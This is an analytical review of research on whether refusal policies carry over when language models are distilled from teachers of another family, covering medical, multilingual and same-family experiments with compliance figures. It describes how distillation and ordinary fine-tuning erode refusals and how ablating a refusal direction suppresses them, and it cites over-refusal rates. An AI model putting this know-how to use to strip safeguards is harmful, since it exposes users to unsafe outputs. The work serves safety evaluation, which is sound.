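# Refusal policies in models distilled from another model family

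## How refusals could pass from one model to another

Distillation trains one language model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The model being trained is called the starting model before distillation and the student afterwards. Developers mostly distil to get a small, cheap model that performs nearly as well as a large one. A model family is a line of models with one developer and one pretraining history, such as Llama, Qwen or Claude. The best available teacher often belongs to a different family from the student.

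A model's refusal policy is the set of requests it is observed to decline, deflect or answer only in part. Two model families rarely have exactly the same policy, so when a developer trains a Llama model on text from Claude, the student could keep Llama's policy, adopt Claude's, or end up with an unintended mixture. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, warns in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that outsiders can copy a model's abilities "without necessarily replicating the accompanying safety measures". The brief reports no experiment, and the Forum's members have a commercial interest in discouraging such copying. The warning may still be right, but it doesn't account for the starting model, which often already refuses some requests.

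### How a model comes to refuse

Models learn to refuse mainly at the end of training. In pretraining, a developer trains a network to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a vast body of text, and the resulting model continues whatever text it gets. Given a request for bomb instructions, it may write instructions, a second question, or a forum moderator's rebuke. It has no steady refusal policy, so a starting model that has had only pretraining has hardly any policy to lose. Instruction training then gets the model to treat a prompt as a request and respond to it, and safety training gets it to turn some requests down. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (König, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) names two common methods for safety training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards replies that human raters prefer,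 and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse replies.

Each developer writes its own rules, picks its own training prompts and decides how much over-refusal (declining harmless requests) it will tolerate. The differences between companies are stable. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit that used ToxiGen, a set of statements about social groups, over-refusal was 6.6% for Llama-2-7B and 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmful compliance rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer, stayed below 0.12% across those generations. Over-refusal was low in Qwen models throughout. The audit attributes these patterns to post-training (everything after pretraining), but models in one family also share pretraining data, so the comparison cannot fully separate the two. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also points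 to post-training. Refusal rates did not follow model size, and Mixtral 8x7B refused least, probably because its developer had done no explicit safety tuning.

Some refusals are common to nearly all safety-trained models, such as refusals to give weapons instructions. Others are specific to one developer. Research on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 calls the two kinds global and local censorship. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* lists both. Its categories of declined request include cyber harm and biological harm, which most developers restrict in some form, and help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. A student model could have learned from many sources to decline to explain nerve agents, but if a Llama-based student declined to help Anthropic's competitors, that would be much harder to explain without a Claude teacher.

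Models from different developers also differ in how they word refusals. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined scenarios on which models disagreed, and found that Claude models tend to decline softly, with some explanation, while OpenAI models more often give a flat one-line refusal on chemical risks. Such wording may not reliably identify a student's teacher, because it can vary widely within a model family. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a taxonomy of refusal phrasing, found apology or regret in 14% of refusals from Qwen3-8B and 61% from Qwen3-32B. A student could also adopt a teacher's phrasing without changing which requests it declines.

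### Response, logit and on-policy distillation

Response distillation is fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote. The developer collects prompts, sends each one to the teacher, stores the replies, usually throws out the bad ones, and trains the starting model to reproduce the rest. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher reply with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_L$, the training minimises the cross-entropy loss

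$$\mathcal{L}_{CE}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to each token, given the prompt and the tokens so far. Each token pulls on the student in proportion to how unlikely the student was to write it, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from an AI company, explains. If the teacher refused and the starting model would have answered, most of the pull comes from the opening words of the refusal.

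Logit distillation uses more of the teacher. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and here the student learns from the teacher's probability $q(v)$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary at each position, instead of from the one token that the teacher happened to write. The usual loss is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

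$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v q(v) \log \frac{q(v)}{p_\theta(v)} = \mathrm{CE}(q, p_\theta) - H(q)$$

The last term, $H(q)$, is the teacher's entropy, which measures its uncertainty about the next token. The student cannot change this term, so minimising forward KL is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities. When a developer has only the teacher's text, the full distribution is replaced by the single token observed, and the loss becomes that of ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's replies, as the textbook treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. In this sense, response distillation is logit distillation with a noisier target. The noise matters for borderline requests because if a teacher refuses a request 30% of the time, its probabilities reflect that rate, while a single stored reply is either a refusal or an answer.

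Both methods train the student on text the teacher wrote, and afterwards the student has to continue text of its own. If it opens a reply in a way that the teacher never would, it is in territory the training did not cover. On-policy distillation addresses this in four steps:

1. The student writes its own reply to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token of that reply.
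3. The developer takes the difference between the student's and the teacher's log-probability at each token.
4. A reinforcement-learning update makes tokens less likely where the student's probability is well above the teacher's.

Averaged over the student's own choices, the difference in the third step is the reverse KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{v \sim p_\theta}\left[\log p_\theta(v) - \log q(v)\right]$$

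The source of the text and the divergence used to score it are separate choices. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a version that uses student-written text with forward KL. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) distinguishes objectives that score whole replies from those that treat each next token separately.

The choice between forward and reverse KL could affect which refusals a student learns. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), forward KL penalises a student for giving low probability to anything the teacher considers likely, while reverse KL ignores teacher behaviour that the student never produces. Suppose a model can only refuse or answer, and that the teacher refuses some request half the time while the starting model refuses it once in a thousand tries. Forward KL is then about 2.8 (in natural-log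 units) and grows without limit as the student's refusals get rarer. Reverse KL is about 0.69 and never exceeds $\ln 2$, however rare those refusals become. If the teacher instead refuses 999 times in a thousand, both divergences are about 6.9. Reverse KL should therefore push the student towards consistent refusals about as strongly as forward KL does, but towards occasional ones much less strongly. This is arithmetic about the losses rather than a finding about real models, but it gives a reason to expect refusals to transfer unevenly.

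A low loss does not prove that the student has copied anything. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes on-policy runs with Llama-3.1-8B teachers where forward KL became small early in training only because teacher and student were both close to guessing at random among all tokens. Finding out the student's refusal policy requires testing the student on actual requests.

### What a proprietary teacher allows

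Developers who can use a teacher model only through a proprietary interface are mostly limited to response distillation. *OmniOPD* (2026) describes GPT, Claude and Gemini as models that return text and no logits, which excludes them from standard on-policy distillation. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its interface can return log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support can vary by model (OpenAI, *Create chat completion*). These might well show from the first word whether a refusal is likely. But they cover only text that OpenAI's own model generates, so a developer cannot submit a student's reply for scoring.

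In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) worked around the need for the teacher's token probabilities by using only its text. They trained a second model, a discriminator, to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, and rewarded the student for replies that the discriminator scored highly. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and 200,000 prompts, their Qwen2.5-14B student went from 50.0 to 52.1 on an automatic chat-quality score, where the teacher got 51.7. The result is evidence that on-policy training from text alone can work, but the score rates general chat and doesn't measure refusals. Chi and colleagues also note that losses on token probabilities are awkward to use when teacher and student divide text into different tokens. This mismatch is common between model families, and it pushes developers towards response distillation even when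 the teacher's weights are public.

Part of a proprietary teacher's refusal policy may never reach the training text. Recent Claude models come with safety classifiers that can decline a request. When one does so before any output, Anthropic returns a reply with empty content, so the student has no refusal to imitate. If the caller has enabled automatic fallback, another Claude model may answer instead, and the stored record contains an answer to a request that the first model's safeguards had blocked. Developers of reasoning models also typically hide the full reasoning from users, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so any deliberation about whether to refuse is usually missing too. Laboratory experiments with an open-weight teacher have neither gap unless the experimenters create it.

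The prompts matter as much as the interface. The teacher may refuse few or none of the questions in a mathematics and coding set, and a developer who wants a helpful student may delete any refusals. The teacher's policy could then reach the student only by less direct routes, such as answers to requests that the student would have declined before distillation, or the transfer of traits through unrelated data, which is still debated.

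### The background findings

Imitating proprietary chatbots became common in 2023. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on text from an OpenAI GPT-3.5 model, and the makers of Vicuna similarly used ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. A 2023 paper by Gudibande and colleagues, which Thinking Machines cites, cautioned that such models can learn the original chatbot's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. Later that year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning a safety-trained model on harmless instructions can weaken its refusals, even if the developer doesn't intend this. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends on a single direction in the activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. Researchers find this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from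 the average for harmful ones. Pushing the activations the opposite way suppresses refusals.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models into smaller, already safety-trained models of the same family, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. When training used each family's chat template, the special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, the smaller models' rate of compliance with harmful requests from the HarmBench set rose from 12.2% to 39.8% for Llama, from 11.6% to 19.6% for Gemma and from 17.7% to 30.8% for Qwen. Without the markers in training, the rates were 29.8% for Llama, 14.3% for Gemma and 17.8% for Qwen.

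The refusal direction also moved in students trained with the chat template. Budathoki and colleagues compared each student's direction with the starting model's by cosine similarity, where 1 means no rotation. With the template, similarity fell to 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama; without it, similarity stayed at 0.97 or above. However, an intact refusal direction does not guarantee intact refusals. The Llama student trained without the template more than doubled its harmful compliance, though its direction hardly moved (0.97). These results show that distillation can damage a refusal policy, but they come only from same-family pairs with open weights, so they cannot show what a GPT or Claude teacher would put in its place.

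### Telling the outcomes apart

After cross-family distillation, a model may keep its original refusal policy or adopt the teacher's. It may also mix the two, refusing as the teacher does on some topics or phrasings and as it originally did on others. Or it may refuse less than either the teacher or the starting model. A developer who compares only overall refusal rates can easily mistake one of these outcomes for another.

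In a hypothetical test of 100 prompts, the teacher and the starting model each refuse 50. Both refuse the same 30, each refuses 20 that the other answers, and both answer the remaining 30. The table gives the number of refusals from four hypothetical students.

| Outcome | Both refuse (30) | Only starting model refuses (20) | Only teacher refuses (20) | Both answer (30) | Total refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
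| Starting policy survives | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Teacher's policy replaces it | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| The two mix | 30 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Refusal weakens | 12 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 20 |

The first three students, the teacher and the starting model each refuse 50 prompts, so the totals don't show which model's policy a student follows. Only the 40 disagreement prompts, which the teacher and the starting model treat differently, can show this, because on each one the student must match one model or the other.

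It is still a mistake to count only how often the student matches the teacher and how often it matches the starting model. The mixed student matches the teacher on 20 of the 40 disagreement prompts. The weakened student also matches it on 20, because answering a request that only the starting model refuses counts as agreeing with the teacher. A tester has to report results separately for the prompts that only the teacher refuses and those that only the starting model refuses, and to check the 30 prompts that both refuse for general weakening.

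A model's decision to refuse the same prompt can also vary from one try to the next. A prompt that the starting model refuses 60% of the time can land in the disagreement group by chance. On a second run, replies will tend to return toward that usual rate, which looks like an effect of training. Researchers can avoid this error by choosing the disagreement prompts from one batch of replies and measuring all three models on fresh replies.

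The natural summary number is the share of the gap closed:

$$g = \frac{r_{\text{student}} - r_{\text{start}}}{r_{\text{teacher}} - r_{\text{start}}}$$

where $r$ is any rate measured on the same prompts, such as refusal or harmful compliance. Zero means no change, 1 means the teacher's level, and a negative value means movement away from the teacher. If the starting model complies with 10% of harmful prompts, the teacher with 50% and the student with 30%, the share is 0.5. Over all 100 prompts in the invented test the denominator is zero and the share does not exist. Within each group of disagreement prompts it does, and there it separates the hard cases: the mixed student scores 0.5 in both groups, while the weakened one scores 0.8 where only the starting model refused and 0.2 where only the teacher did.

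A small denominator is nearly as bad as a zero one. König and colleagues used a similar measure on students of teachers whose refusals they had deliberately suppressed. At their strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92 of 100 harmful prompts, up from 4, and the student complied with 60, which gave a ratio of 0.61. At the weakest setting, the teacher went from 4 to 5, and the student complied with 7 prompts, against 6 for its comparison student. The ratio was 1.00, apparently complete transfer, but the numerator and denominator were each a difference of one prompt. König and colleagues call that figure unreliable, and a rate near 5% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about two points. When two models start close together, it is better to report the raw rates.

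### The controls a test needs

Any test of transfer needs two controls. The first is the starting model's score on the same prompts, under the same judge. Without it, researchers cannot tell whether the student learned to refuse during distillation or already refused before it. The second is another student trained in the same way, from the same starting model, on text from a different source. Almost any kind of fine-tuning can weaken refusals, so a change that appears with every source of text is not a transfer of the teacher's policy.

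König and colleagues used such a control, a student of the unmodified teacher, as their baseline instead of the starting model. The choice made little difference in their results. The control complied with 6 harmful prompts and the starting model with 4, so using the starting model would have given 0.64 instead of 0.61. The baseline matters much more in the results from Budathoki and colleagues, who also fine-tuned each starting model on the dataset's own reference answers, without a teacher. The Qwen model's harmful compliance on HarmBench rose from 17.7% to 30.8% with the teacher and to 31.9% without one, so fine-tuning without a teacher is enough to account for the whole rise. For Llama, it accounts for about 10 of the 28 points. The other 17 or so came with the teacher's probabilities, but they do not necessarily reflect the teacher's refusal policy, because the same teacher produced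 a rise of 1.3 points when the student used the chat template and the teacher did not.

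## A medical model's ordinary answers copied into Llama 3

A developer who wants a cheap medical model will mostly ask the teacher ordinary medical questions, which it has no reason to refuse. Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, tested how training on the answers affects the student's safety. They sent 48,000 questions from public medical datasets to Meditron-7B, a medical model, and kept only the text of its replies, as a customer of a proprietary model would have to. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 25,000 of the question-and-answer pairs, using LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They put the cost at about $12.

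For the safety test, Jahan and Sun wrote 50 harmful medical prompts on topics such as forged prescriptions, self-harm and biological weapons. Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The student gave unsafe replies to 43 prompts (86%), the teacher to 33 (66%) and the starting model to 23 (46%). The share of the gap closed is therefore

$$g = \frac{86 - 46}{66 - 46} = 2.0$$

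The student rose to the teacher's level and then by the same amount again, so copying can explain at most half of the rise.

Jahan and Sun also report how often each model gave a substantive answer instead of declining: 14% of the time for the teacher, 78% for the starting model and 94% for the student. On this measure the share is −0.25, which means that the student moved away from the teacher. The teacher was less permissive than the starting model on this measure but more permissive when judged by unsafe replies. The teacher's two results are also hard to reconcile. If Meditron declined 86% of the prompts and gave unsafe replies to 66%, then at least 52% of its replies both declined and were unsafe. A few replies might have done both, such as one that called faking a heart attack possible but unethical, but half seems far too many. The finding that the student was more permissive than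 the starting model is more reliable, because it holds on both measures.

### Little refusal training on either side

The teacher, Meditron-7B, had little refusal policy to pass on, although Jahan and Sun describe it as a safety-aligned model whose safeguards failed to carry over. Its developer, the Swiss university EPFL, states in the *Model Card for Meditron-7B-v1.0* that the model is Llama-2-7B further pretrained on medical text, with no instruction training, and that it needs more alignment work before any medical use. In *MedSafetyBench*, a test of medical safety, Han, Kumar and colleagues (2024) also class Meditron as a model without safety alignment, to their knowledge. When they asked Meditron-7B to talk someone into a chemotherapy trial by hiding the risks, it gave assurances that the drug was very safe. The change of family was also slight, because Meditron comes from Llama 2 and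 the student from Llama 3.

The starting model had probably not learned to refuse either. Jahan and Sun call it "LLaMA-3 8B base", which suggests the pretrained version of Llama 3. Meta used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety only on the instruction-tuned version. The name isn't conclusive, since some researchers use "base" for any model they have yet to fine-tune, but the replies also fit a pretrained model. At least 32% of them were substantive and still judged safe, as one would expect from a model that often strays from the question.

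If the starting model was only pretrained, the experiment differs from the 2023 finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a safety-trained model's refusals, because a pretrained model would have few refusals to lose. Training it on thousands of directly answered questions would teach it to answer questions, including harmful ones, and this could account for much of the 40-point rise.

The amount of data needed supports the same conclusion. A student trained on 5,000 pairs gave unsafe replies to 76% of the prompts, and one trained on 10,000 reached 86%, the same as the main student. A student trained on only 1,000 pairs from PubMedQA, a set of questions about research abstracts, reached 68%, and one trained on more than 20,000 pairs from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, reached 84%. Jahan and Sun take the difference between these last two results as a sign that the type of question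 matters, but the MedQA set was over twenty times as large, so size could explain it equally well.

There is also little evidence that the student imitated Meditron closely. On harmless prompts, BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, was 0.50 between the starting model and Meditron but 0.42 between the student and Meditron, so by this measure training took the student further from its teacher. Cosine similarity between text embeddings rose only from 0.32 to 0.35. Jahan and Sun quote higher figures for the student's similarity to the teacher in their discussion, but their results table lists those figures as the similarity between the student and the starting model.

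### Reading the 50 prompts one group at a time

Jahan and Sun report that the student and teacher received the same safety verdict on 40 prompts, the student and starting model on 28, and the teacher and starting model on 34. Together with the totals, these counts determine how the student did on each group of prompts.

The teacher and starting model differed on 16 prompts, and on each of those the student had to disagree with exactly one of them. Wherever the teacher and starting model agreed, the student disagreed with both or neither. The student's 10 disagreements with the teacher and 22 with the starting model add up to 32. Subtracting 16 and halving the rest gives 8 prompts on which the student broke with both. Only one breakdown fits this and the three totals:

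| Unsafe replies before distillation | Prompts | Unsafe replies from the student |
|---|---|---|
| From both teacher and starting model | 20 | 20 |
| From the teacher only | 13 | 13 |
| From the starting model only | 3 | 2 |
| From neither | 14 | 8 |

The student sided with its teacher, Meditron, on 14 of the 16 disagreement prompts, but this is weak evidence of transfer because a student that gave an unsafe reply to every prompt would have sided with Meditron on 13. Meditron replied safely to only three of the 16, so only those three could show the student picking up its caution, and the student was unsafe on two of them. The student also gave unsafe replies to 8 of the 14 prompts that both other models had handled safely, which is hard to explain as imitation.

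The small test set makes the comparison with the teacher less certain than the rise itself. Between the starting model and the student, 21 prompts went from safe to unsafe and one went the other way, which is very unlikely to be chance. Between the starting model and the teacher, the split was 13 to 3, and the 95% interval for the gap is about 5 to 35 points. With the student's rise held fixed at 40 points, the share of the gap closed could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 7.5, so the figure of 2.0 is best read as a sign that the student's rise is more than the teacher can account for.

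A larger test with 5,000 harmful prompts gave a smaller rise. The student gave unsafe replies to 65.3% of the prompts, the teacher to 48.9% and the starting model to 47.7%. The share of the gap closed comes out at 14, but this figure is not meaningful because the teacher and starting model were so close. Many of the prompts were rewordings of one another, so they carry less information than 5,000 separate requests would. The largest increase was in Llama Guard's specialised advice category, which includes dangerous medical instructions, where the count rose from 930 replies for the starting model to 1,685 for the student. That would fit a model that had learned to give medical instructions more readily.

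Jahan and Sun argue that their method would also work on proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Collecting answers probably would, since it requires only text. Their safety result is harder to extend because a teacher that refuses most harmful requests would put most disagreement prompts in the group where only the starting model is unsafe, and their study had only three prompts in that group. Including refusals in the training data may not help either, since *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports safety losses in students that learned from refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini.

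### The missing control

Jahan and Sun did not train a control student on medical answers from another source. They repeated the training with different random seeds but reported how much results varied between seeds only for similarity scores, not for safety.

The nearest substitute is *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, by Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two sets of harmless instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, using 14,624 pairs from each. They describe both models as instruction-tuned, but link to versions with the names of the pretrained releases. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories, rose substantially for both models after fine-tuning on either dataset.

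Fraser and colleagues then kept the questions but replaced the answers with the Llama model's own. Fine-tuning on those did far less damage, and one pass through the Dolly version made the model slightly safer. So the damage came mainly from learning to write answers unlike the model's own, not from the training procedure alone.

This finding matters for distillation between families because a model from another family will usually supply text that is unfamiliar to the student. Text written by people can also weaken safety, as the Dolly answers did, along with the Alpaca answers, which came from an OpenAI model. A teacher can therefore cause a student to lose refusals without passing on any policy of its own.

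Fraser and colleagues also found that after four passes through Dolly, the Llama model's harmful compliance ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the random seed and the sampling of replies. A difference of a few points between single runs of two students is therefore weak evidence that one complies more than the other.

### The same loss without a change of family

Budathoki and colleagues distilled safety-trained Llama, Gemma and Qwen students from teachers in the same family. They also trained control students without a teacher, using only Dolly's reference answers. For the distilled students, half of the training loss came from those answers and half from forward KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities.

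The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful compliance from each starting model. "Chat" means training with the family's chat template, and "plain" means training without it. All tests for this table used chat formatting.

| Student and training format | SORRY-Bench, no teacher | SORRY-Bench, with teacher | HarmBench, no teacher | HarmBench, with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, chat | +2.0 | +4.1 | +10.3 | +27.6 |
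| Llama 3B, plain | +0.4 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +17.6 |
| Gemma 2B, chat | +37.1 | +35.3 | +1.7 | +8.0 |
| Gemma 2B, plain | +12.7 or +1.8 | +3.1 | +8.8 | +2.7 |
| Qwen 3B, chat | +5.4 | +4.7 | +14.3 | +13.1 |
| Qwen 3B, plain | −1.1 | −1.4 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

One cell has two values because Budathoki and colleagues give different figures for it in different tables. On two other sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, the students with a teacher and chat formatting became 1.5 to 8.3 points more compliant. Several of the no-teacher figures for those sets seem to be fractions, while the others are percentages, so they can't be used as a control.

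The largest loss of refusals in the table is Gemma's on SORRY-Bench. The distilled student complied with 51.4% of the harmful requests with chat formatting, up from 16.0%, but only 19.2% with plain formatting. The chat-formatted control, which had no teacher, lost slightly more than the distilled student, so the reference answers and the formatting were enough to produce the whole effect.

Training with plain formatting protects refusals less than it first appears to, because part of its advantage comes from testing the students with chat formatting. When Budathoki and colleagues tested the plain-trained students with plain formatting too, SORRY-Bench compliance was 15.5 points above the starting model for Llama, 21.1 for Gemma and 12.7 for Qwen. In the chat-formatted test, the same students had changed by no more than 3.1 points. So the training did weaken their refusals, mostly in the format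 it used. Deployed models normally run with chat formatting, so plain-format training could still be useful in practice. It would not help against a user who can remove the chat markers, as anyone running an open-weight model can.

### Separating the teacher's format from the student's

In a further experiment, Budathoki and colleagues gave the teacher and student different formats during training. Harmful compliance changed by less than one point for both Llama and Gemma on either test when only the teacher used chat formatting, and rose by 1.2 to 2.3 points when only the student used it. The large losses appeared when both used it.

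Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause, but their results better fit the explanation that the damage depends on teacher and student using the same format. The Llama student lost 17.6 points on HarmBench when both formats were plain, compared with 1.3 points when only the student used chat formatting.

The mismatched teacher may have helped preserve the student's refusals. Half of the loss still came from the reference answers in chat formatting, and training on those alone had raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench compliance by 37.1 points. When a plain-formatted teacher supplied the other half, compliance rose by 2.3 points. The teacher's probabilities evidently affect how much of the original refusal policy survives, but it is unclear why a mismatch would preserve it. A developer who has only a proprietary model's text couldn't use this method, because it requires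 the teacher's probabilities.

Fine-tuning may also have weakened the teachers' refusals before distillation started. Budathoki and colleagues label the teachers as fine-tuned in one table, where the Llama teacher's usefulness score is 30.4. The released model scored 20.2 and a version fine-tuned with chat formatting scored 30.3, so the teacher was probably the fine-tuned version. The same fine-tuning raised the larger Gemma model's compliance on SORRY-Bench from 12.1% to 46.4%. If that fine-tuned model was the teacher, the Gemma student's compliance moved toward the teacher's by about 1.2 times the initial gap, but if the teacher was the released model, the student moved away from it. Either way, the control student reached 53.2% compliance without a teacher.

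### Changes inside the students

Budathoki and colleagues found that chat-formatted distillation rotated the refusal direction and also brought harmful and harmless prompts closer together along it. The separation shrank by 52% in Gemma, 30% in Qwen and 9% in Llama. With plain formatting, it changed by no more than 7% in any of them.

The size of the internal change doesn't predict the behaviour very well across families, since Llama had the smallest loss of separation but the largest rise on HarmBench. Small tests on 40 harmful prompts give better evidence that the refusal direction matters. When the researchers added the starting model's refusal direction to the plain-trained students, harmful compliance fell in all three families, for example from 15% to 5% in Llama. When they removed the direction from the chat-trained students, compliance rose from 25% to 62.5% in Gemma and from 20%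 to 55% in Qwen, so those students had evidently kept part of their refusal mechanism through distillation. In Llama, removal lowered compliance, but mainly because nine of the 40 replies became repetitive or wandered off topic.

Budathoki and colleagues did not report these internal measurements for the students trained without a teacher, so the shift can't show whether the teacher had any effect beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning.

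### How much to blame on the teacher

Across the six chat-formatted comparisons in the table, harmful compliance rose by an average of 15.5 points with a teacher and 11.8 without one. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless answers was therefore enough to produce about three-quarters of the average increase. In three of the six comparisons, harmful compliance rose slightly more without a teacher.

Most of the remaining quarter comes from one result, Llama on HarmBench, where the teacher seems to add 17 points. This effect depends heavily on the loss function. When Budathoki and colleagues used reverse KL, or a mixture of forward and reverse KL, the student's compliance rose by about 14 points instead of 27.6, compared with 10.3 without a teacher. The distilled student complied with 39.8% of HarmBench prompts, while the larger Llama model complied with 8.7% as released and 15.7% after chat-formatted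 fine-tuning, so the extra compliance was not the teacher's own policy.

Without a control, we can't divide the Meditron student's 40-point rise in the same way. But Meditron had little refusal training, its student barely came to resemble it, and the student gave unsafe answers to prompts that Meditron handled safely. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning taught a pretrained model to answer whatever it was asked, and that answers from almost any other source would have had much the same effect.

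## OpenAI o1-mini's refusals taught to Llama, Gemma and Qwen

The Meditron experiment used a teacher with few refusals to pass on, and questions that gave it little reason to refuse. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup much more likely to transfer refusals. The teacher was o1-mini, a proprietary reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The training prompts dealt with sensitive and harmful subjects, the student models had all had safety training before distillation, and the aim was to pass on the teacher's refusals.

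They hoped in particular to improve safety outside English, where most models are weaker. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 gave unsafe replies to 0.95% of harmful prompts in English and to an average of 5.96% in nine other languages. Writing new safety data for every language is expensive, so copying a model that already refuses well in many languages looked like a cheap alternative.

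### How the experiment worked

The training prompts came from XSafety, which Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *All Languages Matter*. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages. Zhang and colleagues sent all of them, about 28,000, to o1-mini. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-IT and Qwen3-8B on the replies, using LoRA and two passes through the data. They could use only o1-mini's text, because OpenAI did not provide token probabilities for that model.

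The test prompts came from MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues built from 315 harmful English prompts and human translations into nine other languages, for 3,150 prompts in all. Only four of its ten languages (English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali) were also in the fine-tuning data. GPT-4o labelled each reply safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant). A safe reply can be a refusal or a harmless answer, so the test doesn't measure refusals directly.

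On this test, o1-mini complied with 3.1% of the harmful prompts. The table compares that rate with the rates for the three main students and for three larger ones that Zhang and colleagues trained to check whether size made a difference.

| Starting model | Before distillation | After distillation | Change (points) | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | +1.4 | −0.15 |
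| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | +16.6 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | +2.6 | −1.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3.2% | 11.6% | +8.4 | gap too small |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.8% | 11.6% | +6.8 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.9% | 7.7% | +0.9 | −0.2 |

All six models moved away from their teacher, o1-mini. The exact shares mean little for the Gemma models and Qwen3-8B because they started within three points of o1-mini.

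Llama-3-8B is the doubtful case. Four training runs with different random seeds gave 13.94%, 11.90%, 11.68% and 11.97%. Zhang and colleagues report a mean of 12.73%, but the four figures average 12.37%, slightly below the starting model's 12.5%. The share of the gap closed is therefore 0.01, and it is fair to conclude that Llama did not change. In the three lower runs, safe replies fell from 77.3% to about 71% and invalid ones rose from about 10% to about 17%, so some of the apparent safety came from incoherent replies rather than better refusals.

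The other two rises are much larger than the variation between runs. Gemma-2-2B averaged 19.7% over five runs, none below 18.8%, and Qwen3-8B averaged 8.6%, none below 8.1%.

Small differences also depend on which model judges the replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o graded the same 3,150 Llama replies, and Haiku labelled 1.9 percentage points more of them unsafe. That difference is larger than Llama's change in the table and about as large as the original gap between Gemma-2-2B and o1-mini, but it is too small to explain a rise of 16.6 points.

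### What kind of failure this was

Zhang and colleagues report totals rather than results for disagreement prompts, but the totals are enough to classify Gemma-2-2B as a case of general weakening rather than a mixture of two policies. The student trained from it gave unsafe replies to 21.6% of the test prompts. At most 3.1 percentage points of that can come from prompts where o1-mini was also unsafe, and at most 5.0 from prompts where the starting model was. That leaves at least 13.5% of the test prompts, more than 400, on which the student gave an unsafe reply but neither its teacher nor its starting model did. The same calculation gives no lower bound for Llama-3-8B or Qwen3-8B because their unsafe reply rates rose too little.

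Zhang and colleagues think differences in architecture explain why the Gemma models did so badly, but this is doubtful because Llama-2-13B lost more safety than Gemma-3-12B. Starting safety may matter more. The three models that began at or below 5.0% rose by 6.8 to 16.6 points, while the other three rose by 2.6 points or less. With only six models this could be chance, but it makes sense that a model with more careful refusals would have more safety to lose.

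The method was meant to teach safety across languages, but it didn't help Llama-3-8B overall in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, where the model had the most room to improve. Each of these languages makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a web archive that developers use for pretraining. Llama-3-8B complied with 20.2% of harmful prompts in the three languages before training and 20.4% afterwards, while o1-mini complied with 4.1%. Swahili and Javanese each improved by two or three percentage points, so Bengali must have worsened by roughly five or six, even though it was the only one of the three in the training data.

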